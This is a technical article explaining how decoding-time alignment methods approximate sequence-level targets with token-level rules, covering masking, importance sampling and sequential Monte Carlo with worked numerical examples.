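# Token-level approximations of sequence-level targets in decoding-time alignment

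## Language models and targets defined over whole responses

Decoding-time alignment methods steer a language model while it generates text, without changing the model. They adjust the probabilities from which the model draws each token (a word or word fragment), so that the finished text is more likely to please readers or follow some rule. The qualities people want in a response usually depend on the whole of it. A judge scores a finished answer, and an answer is harmless only if no part of it does harm. But a language model generates its answer one token at a time. Most decoding-time methods therefore replace the sampling rule that would be right for whole responses with one that is easier to compute and is based only on the next token. The two sampling rules generally lead to different distributions of responses.

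### Tokens, prefixes and the chain rule

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, typically with tens of thousands of entries. One special token marks the end of a response. The tokens of an unfinished response are called a prefix. Given a prompt and a prefix, the model returns a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and these next-token probabilities sum to one. To generate a response, a program draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the prefix, and repeats this until it draws the end token.

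Write y for a complete response with tokens y₁, y₂, …, yₙ, the last of which is the end token. The chain rule of probability turns the next-token probabilities into the probability of the whole response:

p(y) = p(y₁) · p(y₂ | y₁) · p(y₃ | y₁, y₂) · … · p(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Every factor also depends on the prompt, which the notation omits. Suppose a model assigns probability 0.5 to "I" as the first token, 0.4 to "cannot" after "I", and 0.1 to stopping after "I cannot". The complete response "I cannot" then has probability 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.02.

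A prefix also has a probability, equal to the total probability of all complete responses that begin with it. The prefix "I cannot" has probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, of which 0.02 belongs to the response that stops there and 0.18 to all the longer ones. Each token choice therefore determines which complete responses remain reachable, though the next-token probabilities do not list them.

### Steering instead of retraining

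The standard way to change a language model's behaviour is to change its weights, the numbers that training sets. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, a separate reward model learns to predict their preferences as a score, and further training moves the language model towards high-scoring responses. Decoding-time methods steer a model, called the base model, without changing its weights. The base model may already have had alignment training. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) divides the field into methods that sample several complete responses and keep the best-scoring one, and methods that modify the next-token probabilities as the response is generated.

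The usual argument for steering is that it avoids the cost of fine-tuning. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) points out that fine-tuning is expensive, can damage a model's general capabilities, and has to be repeated whenever the objective or the base model changes. A developer with several applications or user groups, each with its own safety requirements, may have to fine-tune repeatedly. Some people cannot retrain at all because the model's weights are frozen or inaccessible, a case mentioned in *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025). Steering also lets an operator set the strength of alignment for each user or task.

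Steering adds computation to every response. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reports that one method, which combines the outputs of two models, doubles the time and memory that generation takes. For anyone who cannot accept this, the paper suggests using steering to find a good strength, then retraining once at that setting.

### KL divergence

Steering moves the distribution over responses away from the base model's, and most of the theory measures the move by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions q and p over the same responses,

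KL(q‖p) = Σ q(y) · ln( q(y) / p(y) )

where the sum runs over all responses y. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when q and p are identical.

If a prompt has only two possible responses, one safe and one harmful, a base model p might give them probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and a steered model q might give them 0.95 and 0.05. Then KL(q‖p) = 0.95 · ln(0.95/0.8) + 0.05 · ln(0.05/0.2) ≈ 0.094 nats. Swapping the two models gives KL(p‖q) ≈ 0.140 nats, so the order matters. If q never produces the harmful response, KL(q‖p) is 0.223 nats, but KL(p‖q) is infinite because p gives positive probability to a response that has probability zero under q.

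### The reward-tilted target

Let r(y) be the score that a reward model gives to a complete response. The obvious aim, to make the expected score as high as possible, has a degenerate solution: put all the probability on the single highest-scoring response. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse, and they note that it would happen even with a reward that captured human preferences perfectly. Real reward models are imperfect as well, and a language model that strays too far in pursuit of a high score can lose its coherence, a failure known as reward hacking. The common remedy is to charge for distance from the base model and choose the distribution q that maximises

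E_q[r(y)] − β · KL(q‖p)

Here E_q[r(y)] is the average reward of responses drawn from q, and β > 0 sets the price of departing from p. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) describes this KL-regularised objective as canonical for alignment at generation time. Its solution is the reward-tilted target:

g(y) = p(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ p(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

The proof is short, and *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) gives it in much this form. Put the definition of KL divergence into the objective and collect terms, which gives −β · Σ q(y) · ln( q(y) / (p(y) · exp(r(y)/β)) ). By the definition of g, the denominator inside the logarithm equals Z · g(y). The objective is therefore

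β · ln Z − β · KL(q‖g)

The first term does not depend on q, and the second reaches its maximum, zero, exactly when q = g. A sampler that draws from another distribution q therefore falls short of the maximum objective value by β times KL(q‖g). A method can achieve a higher average reward than g but a lower value of this objective because it moves too far from the base model to get that reward.

In the two-response example, suppose the safe response earns a reward of 1 and the harmful one 0, with β = 1. The tilted weights are 0.8 × e ≈ 2.175 and 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. They sum to Z ≈ 2.375, so the target gives the safe response a probability of about 0.916. The target's objective value is about 0.865, compared with 0.8 for the base model and 0.777 for a model that always gives the safe response. Always giving the safe response scores lower than the target because, at this β, raising the probability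 from 0.916 to 1 increases the divergence penalty more than the reward. With β = 0.5, the target's probability of a safe response rises to 0.967, and always giving the safe response scores higher than the base model. The formula does not guarantee that a reward-tilted target is safe, because its safety depends on the reward and the choice of β.

Chittepu and colleagues account for harm explicitly by replacing the reward r(y) with r(y) − λ·c(y), where c(y) is a separate harm score. Raising λ never raises the target's average harm, so a binary search finds the value at which that average meets a chosen budget. The budget limits only the average over prompts and responses, so an individual response can still exceed it.

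### Products of several models

A second kind of target comes from agreement between models. Given models p₁, …, pₖ and a weight for each, the product target is

g(y) = p₁(y)^w₁ · p₂(y)^w₂ · … · pₖ(y)^wₖ / Z

This is a geometric mixture when the weights are positive and sum to one. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that it is the distribution g with the smallest weighted sum of the divergences KL(g‖p₁), …, KL(g‖pₖ). It favours responses that are likely under all the models. If any one model gives a response probability zero, so does the product, whereas an ordinary average keeps every response that at least one model allows. Suppose a second, more cautious model gives the harmful response in the running example a probability of 0.01. The equally weighted product then gives that response a probability of about 0.048, and the average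 gives it 0.105.

One such mixture is closely tied to the reward-tilted target. Liu and colleagues combine a base model p with an aligned version a of the same model:

g(y) = p(y) · [a(y)/p(y)]^λ / Z

If alignment training had reached its optimum at strength β, the ratio a(y)/p(y) would equal exp(r(y)/β) up to a constant. Raising the ratio to the power λ would then give exp(λ·r(y)/β), again up to a constant, which is the tilt for strength β/λ. The two models could therefore be used in place of models retrained at other strengths. A λ below 1 gives weaker alignment than the training did, and a λ above 1 extrapolates to stronger alignment. Real training only approximates the optimum, so the equivalence is approximate.

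Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, point out that exp(r(y)), rescaled to sum to one, is a distribution over responses, so a reward model is one more expert in the product. In their method, the weights on the experts need not sum to one and may even be negative, which is useful when a reward model gives higher scores to responses people like less.

### The base model under a constraint

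Sometimes the requirement is a plain yes or no: the response must be valid computer code, say, or must contain no curse words. Let A be the set of responses that satisfy it. The constrained target is the base model conditioned on A, which Parys, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling*, define as

g(y) = p(y) / Z for y in A, and 0 otherwise, with Z = the sum of p(y) over all y in A

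The target assigns zero probability to responses outside A and preserves the relative probabilities of those inside. If the base model is three times as likely to produce one valid program as another, the same ratio holds under the target. Producing only valid responses is therefore not enough to match the target, since a sampler that always returned the same valid response would satisfy the constraint but be far from the target distribution.

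Rejection sampling is a simple way to sample exactly from the constrained target. It generates complete responses from the base model and discards those that break the constraint. The normalising constant Z is the share of responses that satisfy the constraint. As Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) note in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, each accepted response therefore takes 1/Z attempts on average. Z is 0.8 in the two-response example, so an accepted response takes only 1.25 attempts on average. Parys and colleagues report that in many structured domains, such as code in a restricted language, fewer than one response in a hundred satisfies the constraint.

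### One form for all three

Each of these targets multiplies the base model's probability by a non-negative score on the complete response and then rescales. The score is the potential, written φ(y), and the common form is

g(y) = p(y) · φ(y) / Z, with Z = Σ p(y) · φ(y)

| Target | Potential φ(y) | What Z measures |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-tilted | exp(r(y)/β) | The best attainable value of the objective, which is β · ln Z |
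| Mixture of a base model p and an aligned model a | [a(y)/p(y)]^λ | For λ between 0 and 1, the overlap of the two models: 1 if they are identical, 0 if they share no response |
| Constrained | 1 if y is allowed, 0 if not | The probability that the base model satisfies the constraint |

For a product of more than two models, one serves as the base model p₁, and the potential is p₁(y)^(w₁−1) times the weighted factors of the others. Potentials can also pick out bad behaviour, which testers use to find out what a model might do wrong. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) includes potentials of this kind.

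Korbak and colleagues read the formula as a Bayesian update, with the base model as the prior and the potential as the evidence. From this they draw a useful distinction between choosing a target and sampling from it, each of which can fail separately. If a reward model gives high scores to dangerous advice, a more exact sampler will only reproduce that error more accurately.

### Why nobody can add up Z

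The base model needs no normalising constant, because its next-token probabilities sum to one at every step and, by the chain rule, so do its probabilities over whole responses. After multiplication by a potential, the response probabilities generally no longer sum to one, and computing the normalising constant Z requires a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 strings of 100 tokens, and infinitely many strings if length is unlimited. Each prompt also has its own Z.

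A sum with many terms can sometimes be computed quickly, so the number of terms alone doesn't show that the computation is hard. In *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, Pachet and Roy (2026) prove that a fast general method is unlikely to exist, even for a constraint as simple as "the response is exactly L tokens long". They build a language model from a logical formula with m true-or-false variables. The model first generates m random bits, which assign a truth value to each variable. If the assignment makes the formula true, the model generates the end token next; if not, it adds one more symbol before the end token. The probability that the response is exactly m + 1 tokens long, including the end token, is then the number of satisfying assignments divided by 2^m. Computing this probability exactly would therefore reveal how many assignments satisfy the formula. This makes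 the task #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are easy to check, and no fast method is known for that.

Z is hard to compute exactly mainly because a modern language model's next-token probabilities can depend on the entire prefix, and less because of the constraint. If each probability depended only on a bounded summary of the past, as in a finite-state Markov model, a program could merge all prefixes with the same summary and compute Z exactly for a constraint of this kind.

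The theorem concerns computing Z exactly in the worst case, but estimating Z is often much easier. Z is the average potential of responses drawn from the base model, so a few thousand samples are enough to estimate it accurately if one response in ten satisfies the constraint, but are almost useless if only one in a billion does.

Generating from the target token by token requires more than the exact value of Z for the prompt. At every prefix, it also requires the target's total probability for responses that continue with each candidate token, which is another sum over all possible endings. That sum depends on the average potential of the completions the base model would generate from the extended prefix, called the future value of that prefix.

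## The exact next-token rule and what token-level rules leave out

A decoder that knew the future value of every prefix could sample from the target exactly, one token at a time. Let x be a prefix, xs the same prefix followed by the token s, and V(x) the future value of x:

V(x) = Σ p(y | x) · φ(y)

The sum runs over all complete responses y that begin with x, and p(y | x) is the probability that the base model completes x as y. A complete response has no tokens left to generate, so V(y) = φ(y). For the empty prefix, the sum covers every response, so the future value is Z. Under a constraint, V(x) is the probability that the base model will satisfy the constraint if it continues from x without steering.

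### The exact rule

Consider the target's total probability for all responses that begin with x. Each of them has target probability p(y) · φ(y) / Z, and the chain rule splits p(y) into p(x) · p(y | x). The factor p(x) is common to all of them, so the total is

g(x) = p(x) · V(x) / Z

The same formula holds for xs. The target's probability for the token s after x is g(xs) divided by g(x). Z cancels, p(xs)/p(x) is the base model's next-token probability, and what remains is the exact rule:

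g(s | x) = p(s | x) · V(xs) / V(x)

A token that doubles the expected potential gets twice its base probability. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) derives this rule for reward-tilted targets. In *Attention Meets Reachability*, Alpay and Senturk (2026) prove it for constraints, where it is an instance of Doob's h-transform, a standard construction in probability theory.

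Knowing V would greatly reduce the computation needed to sample from some targets. For these targets, rejection sampling on whole responses needs at least 2ⁿ attempts for a response of n tokens, while a sampler with the true future value needs about two attempts per token (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025, *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*).

### The recursion and the soft Bellman equation

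To average over the completions of x, one can first average over the completions of each xs and then over the next token s:

V(x) = Σ p(s | x) · V(xs)

This is also why the probabilities in the exact rule sum to one. In principle, a program could compute V by starting from the finished responses, where V equals the potential, and working backwards to the empty prefix. As with Z, there are too many possible continuations for this to be practical. *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) gives the amount of computation as the vocabulary size raised to the power of the response length.

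A simpler base model does not always make the future value easy to compute exactly. Pachet and Roy's hardness proof relied on a model whose probabilities depend on the whole prefix. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (Nie, Meng and colleagues, 2026) shows that exact computation is #P-hard for general context-free grammars, the kind that describe programming languages, even if the base model ignores the prefix and draws every token from one fixed distribution.

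For a reward-tilted target it is convenient to put the future value on the same scale as the reward. Let U(x) = β · ln V(x). A finished response then has U(y) = r(y), and the recursion becomes

U(x) = β · ln Σ p(s | x) · exp(U(xs)/β)

This is the soft Bellman equation. In reinforcement learning, a Bellman equation defines the value of a state in terms of the values of the states that can follow it. The ordinary version takes the maximum over the available next steps, and the soft version replaces that maximum with the logarithm of an average of exponentials. Blondel and colleagues derive it from the chain rule of probability, without any argument about optimal behaviour.

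The soft value U(x) can differ from the average reward of the completions. *The Optimal Decoder is Tilted Temperature* (2026) makes this point for a more general family of targets. Suppose every completion of one prefix has a reward of 0.5, while the completions of another have rewards of 1 or 0 with equal probability. The average rewards are the same, and at β = 10 the soft values are nearly the same, at 0.5 and about 0.51. At β = 0.1, the uncertain prefix has a soft value of about 0.93, and the exact rule multiplies the odds of choosing it over the other prefix by about 74. This is less risky than it looks because the exact rule also steers the tokens that follow and will almost always reach the completions with a reward of 1. A decoder that chose the uncertain prefix and then stopped steering would get a reward of 0 half the time.

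### The token-level rule

A token-level rule puts something computable in the place of V. Let ψ(x) be a provisional score for unfinished text, equal to 1 for the empty prefix and to φ(y) for a finished response. In the form that Loula and colleagues use, the rule q draws the next token with probability

q(s | x) = p(s | x) · [ψ(xs)/ψ(x)] / Lₜ, with Lₜ = Σ p(s | x) · ψ(xs)/ψ(x)

The step normaliser Lₜ sums over only the vocabulary, so the decoder can compute it at every step. The provisional score may be zero only where every completion has zero potential; otherwise the rule would never produce some responses that have positive probability under the target.

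Common methods differ in their choice of ψ. Masking sets ψ to 1 if the prefix has a valid completion and to 0 otherwise, so Lₜ is the share of next-token probability that the mask keeps. If the reward is a sum of per-token rewards, ψ can be the exponential of the reward so far divided by β. *Beam Search as Test-Time Self-Distillation via Counterfactual Contexts* (2026) analyses this case and calls the missing factor the future correction. This choice of ψ sets the correction to 1, which is right only at the last token. Multiplying the next-token probabilities of several models and rescaling the result at each step is also a token-level rule. *PoEM* (2026) composes models this way and describes its decoder as an approximation to the distribution over whole responses. Other methods train a network to estimate V and use the estimate as ψ.

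Masking checks whether a valid completion exists but ignores how probable one is. Dang, Song and colleagues (2026) count this among masking's weaknesses in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*. Suppose a base model writes two random bits, and every string except 11 is valid. The target gives 00, 01 and 10 a probability of 1/3 each. Masking gives them 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, because the first bit is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. The probability of starting with 0 is split between 00 and 01, while all the probability of starting with 1 goes to 10.

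### The weight identity

To get the rule's probability for a whole response, multiply its next-token probabilities together. The provisional scores cancel from one step to the next, and only the potential of the finished response remains:

q(y) = p(y) · φ(y) / (L₁ · L₂ · … · Lₙ)

The target is p(y) · φ(y) / Z, with the same numerator. Therefore

g(y) / q(y) = (L₁ · L₂ · … · Lₙ) / Z

The target divides the weight of every response by the same constant, Z, while the token-level rule divides it by the product of the step normalisers, which varies between responses. When that product is below Z, the rule produces the response more often than the target does. A small product means that the response passed through prefixes where most of the base model's next tokens scored badly, and the rule scaled up the remaining tokens.

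Kempton and Burrell (2025), in *Local Normalization Distortion and the Thermodynamic Formalism of Decoding Strategies*, find this ratio in the common practice of dropping unlikely tokens before sampling. In their example, a model continues "The cat sat on" with two more words, and the decoder keeps only the two most likely words at each step. The first step keeps 0.4 of the probability, and the second keeps 0.2 after "a" and 0.8 after "the". The four surviving continuations have a total base probability of 0.26, which is Z. For "a fence", the product of the step normalisers is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, so the target probability is 0.08/0.26, or about 0.31, times the rule's. The rule gives "a fence" a probability of 0.125, and the target gives it 0.038.

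Taking logarithms and averaging over the responses that the rule produces turns the identity into a formula for the error:

KL(q‖g) = ln Z − E_q[ln L₁ + ln L₂ + … + ln Lₙ]

The decoder already computes every Lₜ, so a sample of its own responses is enough to estimate the second term. The first term is the same for all methods on the same prompt, so Loula and colleagues rank methods on a given problem by ln Z − KL(q‖g), which they can estimate without knowing Z. The ranking holds only within a problem, since each problem has its own Z.

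The divergence in the other direction, KL(g‖q), is the average of the same summed logarithms over responses from the target, minus ln Z. Estimating it requires samples from the target, which are usually hard to get. Zhao and colleagues still recommend doing so where possible, because it can show that a sampler misses whole classes of responses.

### A worked example

Suppose a response has two tokens. The base model chooses A as the first token with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. The second token is safe with probability 0.1 after A and 0.9 after B, and the constraint requires it to be safe.

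The future values are V(A) = 0.1 and V(B) = 0.9. The recursion gives Z = 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. The exact rule then gives A a target probability of 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.18 = 0.5.

Masking removes nothing at the first step, because a safe continuation exists after either token. The first token is therefore still A 90% of the time, as in the base model. At the second step, masking removes the unsafe tokens, so the response is always safe.

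| | Base model | Masking | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then safe | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| B, then safe | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Unsafe | 0.82 | 0 | 0 |

The difference comes from how each method handles unsafe responses. Of 1,000 responses from the base model, 900 begin with A and 90 of those are safe; 100 begin with B and 90 of those are safe. Rejection sampling keeps only the 180 safe responses, half of which begin with A. Masking in effect keeps all 1,000 and changes the second token wherever it was unsafe, so 810 responses beginning with A that the target would exclude become safe and are kept.

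The step normalisers are L₁ = 1 for both responses, and L₂ = 0.1 after A and 0.9 after B. The identity gives a ratio of target to rule of 0.1/0.18 ≈ 0.56 for A and 0.9/0.18 = 5 for B, which agrees with the table. The divergence is

KL(q‖g) = ln 0.18 − (0.9 · ln 0.1 + 0.1 · ln 0.9) ≈ −1.715 + 2.083 ≈ 0.37 nats

In the other direction it is about 0.51 nats. Both samplers have a violation rate of zero, so counting violations cannot detect this error. The whole error arises at the first token, where L₁ gives no sign of it. The low normaliser appears one step later, after the decoder has chosen A.

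With a softer target, the same omission changes the violation rate. If a safe response earns a reward of 1 and an unsafe one 0, with β = 0.5, and the rule applies the reward only at the second token, then responses are unsafe 38% of the time under the exact target and 50% under the rule. The divergence between the two is about 0.13 nats, which is smaller than in the masking case, so the size of the divergence is a poor guide to how much harm the error does.

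### When a token-level rule is exact

A token-level rule is exact if and only if the product of step normalisers is the same for every response it can produce. Averaged over the rule's own responses, this product equals Z. In the A/B example, the average is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. The divergence KL(q‖g) is therefore the logarithm of the product's average minus the average of the product's logarithm, which is zero only when the product does not vary.

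Some simple rules meet this condition. In the previous section's "I cannot" example, suppose a decoder forces every response to open with those two tokens. The step normalisers are the tokens' base probabilities, 0.5 and 0.4, then 1 at every later step. Their product is always 0.2, which is Z, so forcing an opening phrase is exact. Masking is also exact when the base model writes n random bits and the constraint requires every bit to be 1, although only one response in 2ⁿ satisfies it. Masking can therefore be exact even when the base model rarely satisfies the constraint, because the error comes from differences in the product of the normalisers between responses.

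A rule that uses the true future value as its provisional score is always exact. Its normaliser is Z at the first step and, by the recursion, 1 at every later step. Scores proportional to the future value also work, because rescaling cancels any factor shared by all candidate tokens. It follows that masking gives the correct next-token probabilities at each prefix if and only if every permitted token there has the same probability of leading to a valid response. Alpay and Senturk prove this result, as do Nie and colleagues.

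Where those probabilities differ, Alpay and Senturk bound the error of a single step by the logarithm of the ratio of the largest to the smallest. In the A/B example this gives ln 9 ≈ 2.20 nats, about six times the actual error. For whole responses, Blondel and colleagues prove that neither divergence can exceed 2T times the largest error in any token's score, where T is the maximum length. If the scores are off by at most 0.01 nats, the bound is 2 nats for 100 tokens and 20 for 1,000. The actual divergence can be smaller, but Rohatgi and colleagues construct cases in which small errors in an estimated future value accumulate as the response gets longer.

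### Reward errors and sampling noise

Exact sampling does not correct a wrong reward model. Suppose the safety check in the A/B example is faulty, and after A it accepts tokens with a total probability of 0.4, although the safe ones have a total probability of only 0.1. The target built on this check gives A a probability of 80%, and 60% of its responses are harmful. With masking based on the same check, 67.5% are harmful, so correcting the token-level error would remove only a small part of the harm, and removing the rest would require a better check.

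Sampling noise is the chance variation in any finite set of responses. If we draw ten responses from the exact sampler, exactly five will begin with A only about a quarter of the time. This variation averages out as the number of responses grows, but about 90% of masked responses would still begin with A even in a set of a million.

Sampling noise can also hide the token-level error. Responses that begin with B make up a tenth of the masked responses but contribute half of the average that estimates Z. In about 35% of samples of ten, none of the ten masked responses begins with B. Every product of step normalisers in such a sample is 0.1, so the estimate of Z is 0.1 instead of 0.18, and the estimated divergence is zero.

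## Weighting and resampling unfinished responses

A decoder that generates several responses to one prompt can correct a token-level rule's error by choosing among them. For each response, the weight identity gives the ratio of its probability under the target to its probability under the rule, up to the constant Z, which cancels when the decoder compares responses to the same prompt. The simplest methods make the correction after every response is finished, while sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) makes it during generation.

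### Choosing among finished responses

Rejection sampling works for constraints and for any other potential with a known upper limit M. The decoder generates a response y from the base model, keeps it with probability φ(y)/M, and otherwise starts again. Each kept response is an exact sample from the target. In the two-response example with β = 1, the potential is e ≈ 2.72 for the safe response and 1 for the harmful one. With M = e, the decoder keeps the safe response every time and the harmful one 37% of the time, which gives the harmful response its target share of about 8.4%. An accepted response takes M/Z attempts on average, about 1.14 here and 5.6 in the A/B example. The number of attempts has no fixed limit, and for many reward models nobody knows a useful M.

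Best-of-n sampling fixes the amount of computation in advance. The decoder draws n responses from the base model and returns the one with the highest reward. In the two-response example, it returns the harmful response only if all n are harmful. With n = 2 this happens 4% of the time, which overshoots the target of 8.4%. Because n must be a whole number, it gives only coarse control.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the divergence of best-of-n from the base model is at most ln n − (n−1)/n nats, a formula that many papers state as the exact value. For n = 10 the formula gives 1.40 nats, but the true divergence in the two-response example is 0.22, the same as for a model that always gives the safe response. The formula is accurate when each individual response is improbable and n is not too large.

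For a yes-or-no constraint, best-of-n with random tie-breaking amounts to rejection sampling with a limit of n attempts. It returns an exact sample from the constrained target if at least one of the n responses is valid, and an invalid response otherwise. With ten responses from the base model in the A/B example, all are invalid 0.82¹⁰ ≈ 14% of the time.

A softer selection rule does approach the reward-tilted target. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) analyses a decoder that draws n responses from the base model and picks one with probability proportional to exp(r(y)/β). With n = 2 and β = 1, the harmful share in the two-response example is 12.6%, and it falls towards 8.4% as n grows. For rewards between 0 and 1, the paper proves that KL(g‖q) is at most sinh²(1/(2β))/n, where q is the distribution of the returned response. Guaranteeing a divergence below 0.1 nats with this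 bound takes three responses at β = 1 and about 55,000 at β = 0.1. The actual divergence may be smaller than the bound, but the paper shows that no rate better than 1/n holds in general.

### Importance sampling

Soft best-of-n is a case of importance sampling, which can draw its responses from any distribution q that gives positive probability to everything the target can produce. This distribution is called the proposal. Each response gets the importance weight

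w(y) = p(y) · φ(y) / q(y)

and the decoder returns one response at random, with probability proportional to its weight. If the proposal is the base model, the weight is just the potential. If it is a token-level rule, the weight is the product of the step normalisers.

In the A/B example, masking produces A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, and the weights are 0.1 for A and 0.9 for B. With one response, the decoder returns B with probability 0.1. With two, both are B with probability 0.01. There is one of each with probability 0.18, and the decoder then picks B with probability 0.9/(0.1 + 0.9) = 0.9. The overall probability of returning B is therefore 0.01 + 0.18 × 0.9 = 0.172. It is about 0.38 with ten responses and about 0.49 with a hundred, and it approaches the target's 0.5 as the number of responses grows.

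The average weight of a batch is also an estimate of Z. For batches of two, it is 0.1 in 81% of cases, 0.5 in 18% and 0.9 in 1%. Its mean is 0.18, which equals Z, so the estimate is unbiased even for small batches. The returned response is biased, because the decoder returns B 17.2% of the time instead of 50%. As Chan and colleagues note for products of models, the sampled distribution is only consistent, meaning that its bias disappears as the number of responses goes to infinity.

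The bias arises because the decoder returns one response from every batch, even when the batch's average weight is low. The 81% of batches that contain only A, for example, have an average weight of just 0.1. If each batch counted in proportion to its average weight, B's share would be (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.5 × 0.9)/0.18, which is exactly 0.5.

*Reject, Resample, Repeat* (Golowich, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a remedy based on this kind of reweighting. The decoder accepts a whole run with a probability that rises with the run's estimate of Z, and otherwise starts again. In the A/B example, accepting each batch of two with probability equal to its estimate divided by 0.9 would remove the bias completely. But it would also discard four batches in five, so each returned response would require generating ten on average, compared with 5.6 for plain rejection sampling.

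### The SMC loop

Importance sampling finishes every response, including those whose first few tokens already make a high potential unlikely. SMC stops some of these early and gives their share of the computation to better prefixes. It runs N responses in parallel, called particles, each with a weight that starts at 1. Loula and colleagues describe three steps, which the program repeats until every particle has reached its end token:

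1. **Extend.** Draw a next token s for each unfinished particle x from the proposal q.
2. **Reweight.** Multiply each extended particle's weight by [p(s | x)/q(s | x)] · [ψ(xs)/ψ(x)], where ψ is the provisional score for unfinished text.
3. **Resample.** Draw N new particles from the current ones, with replacement and with probability proportional to weight, then give each the average weight.

Resampling usually copies a heavy particle several times and drops light ones. The copies share a prefix but can continue differently. If the proposal is the token-level rule built on the same ψ, the reweighting step multiplies each particle's weight by the step normaliser Lₜ. Without resampling, the loop is then the same as importance sampling.

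At every step before the last, the weighted particles approximate an intermediate target, p(x) · ψ(x) normalized over the prefixes at that step. At the last step ψ equals the potential φ, so the final target is correct whatever the intermediate ones were. The average final weight is still an unbiased estimate of Z, because resampling preserves the average weight.

The proposal and the weights can use different information. Loula and colleagues put checks that take little computation into the proposal, where the decoder has to apply them to every token in the vocabulary. They put checks that take more computation, such as running a partial program on a test case, into the weights, where each particle needs only one evaluation. A step can also be longer than a token, such as a whole line in their experiments with Python code.

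Resampling adds random variation of its own, so most implementations do it only when the weights have become very unequal. The usual measure is the effective sample size:

ESS = (w₁ + … + w_N)² / (w₁² + … + w_N²)

The effective sample size equals N when all the weights are equal and 1 when a single particle has all the weight. Suppose one of ten masked responses in the A/B example begins with B. Its weight is 0.9 and the other nine responses each have weight 0.1, so the effective sample size is 1.8²/0.9 = 3.6. A program that resamples below N/2 would resample here, but one that uses Loula and colleagues' example threshold of N/3 would not.

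The effective sample size can be high even when the particles represent the target poorly. For example, if none of the ten masked responses begins with B, all the weights are equal and the effective sample size is 10, although half of the target is missing.

Frequent resampling can also leave many particles with the same prefix. *Sampling for Quality* (2026) counters this with Metropolis–Hastings moves after resampling. Each move proposes a changed version of a particle and accepts it with a probability that leaves the intermediate target unchanged.

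The same loop can serve purposes other than alignment. *Faster LLM Inference via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) proposes tokens with a model that needs less compute than the target model, then weights them by the ratio of the two models' probabilities so that the particles approximate the target model's output.

### Twisted SMC

The loop depends on a provisional score that separates good prefixes from bad ones early. Masking doesn't provide such a score in the A/B example, where the weights differ only once the responses are finished. *Twist, Don't Tilt* (2026) notes more generally that standard SMC gets no guidance at intermediate steps if the target's only weight comes at the end. This happens with a reward model that scores only complete answers.

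Twisted SMC uses an estimate of the future value, called a twist function, as the provisional score. Statisticians developed the technique before large language models existed, and Zhao and colleagues adapted it to language models in 2024 by training a network to supply the estimate. If the estimate equals the true future value, each intermediate target is the sequence-level target's distribution over prefixes.

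The twist can be used in the weights alone, with the base model as the proposal. Suppose the A/B choice opens a long essay, and one of ten particles has chosen B. With the true future values as the twist, the weights after the first token are 0.9 for that particle and 0.1 for each of the others. Resampling then produces five copies of B on average, so the model samples about five continuations of B instead of one.

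The proposal can also use the twist, by drawing each token from the token-level rule built on it. The weight factor for a step is then the same whichever token the decoder draws, so this proposal minimises the variance of the one-step weights. At the last token, using the exact potential φ(y) would mean running a reward model on every possible final token, which would take too much compute. Zhao and colleagues instead use the network's estimate ψ(y) in the proposal there, and include the factor φ(y)/ψ(y) in the final weight to correct for it.

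Suppose the network in the A/B example correctly estimates A's future value as 0.1 but estimates B's as 0.3 instead of 0.9. The proposal then chooses B with probability 0.1 × 0.3/(0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.3) = 0.25. The final weights, calculated with the true potential, are 0.12 for A and 0.36 for B. Their average under the proposal is 0.75 × 0.12 + 0.25 × 0.36 = 0.18, so the estimate of Z is still unbiased. The table gives the probability of returning B for this twist and others when the decoder chooses by weight at the end.

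| Particles | Masking, no twist | Twist scores B at 0.01 | Twist scores B at 0.3 | True future value, 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Limit | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

All four methods converge to the same correct result as the number of particles grows, so a bad estimate only makes them less efficient. That guarantee is little help with only ten particles, where a twist that gives B far too low a value does much worse than no twist at all.

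An estimate of the future value is safer to use as a twist than on its own. *Foresight* (2026) shows this for rare-event simulation, outside language modelling. If a classifier's scores are miscalibrated, using it directly to estimate a rare event's probability gives a biased result with no error bar. Using the same classifier as a twist gives an unbiased estimate with an error bar.

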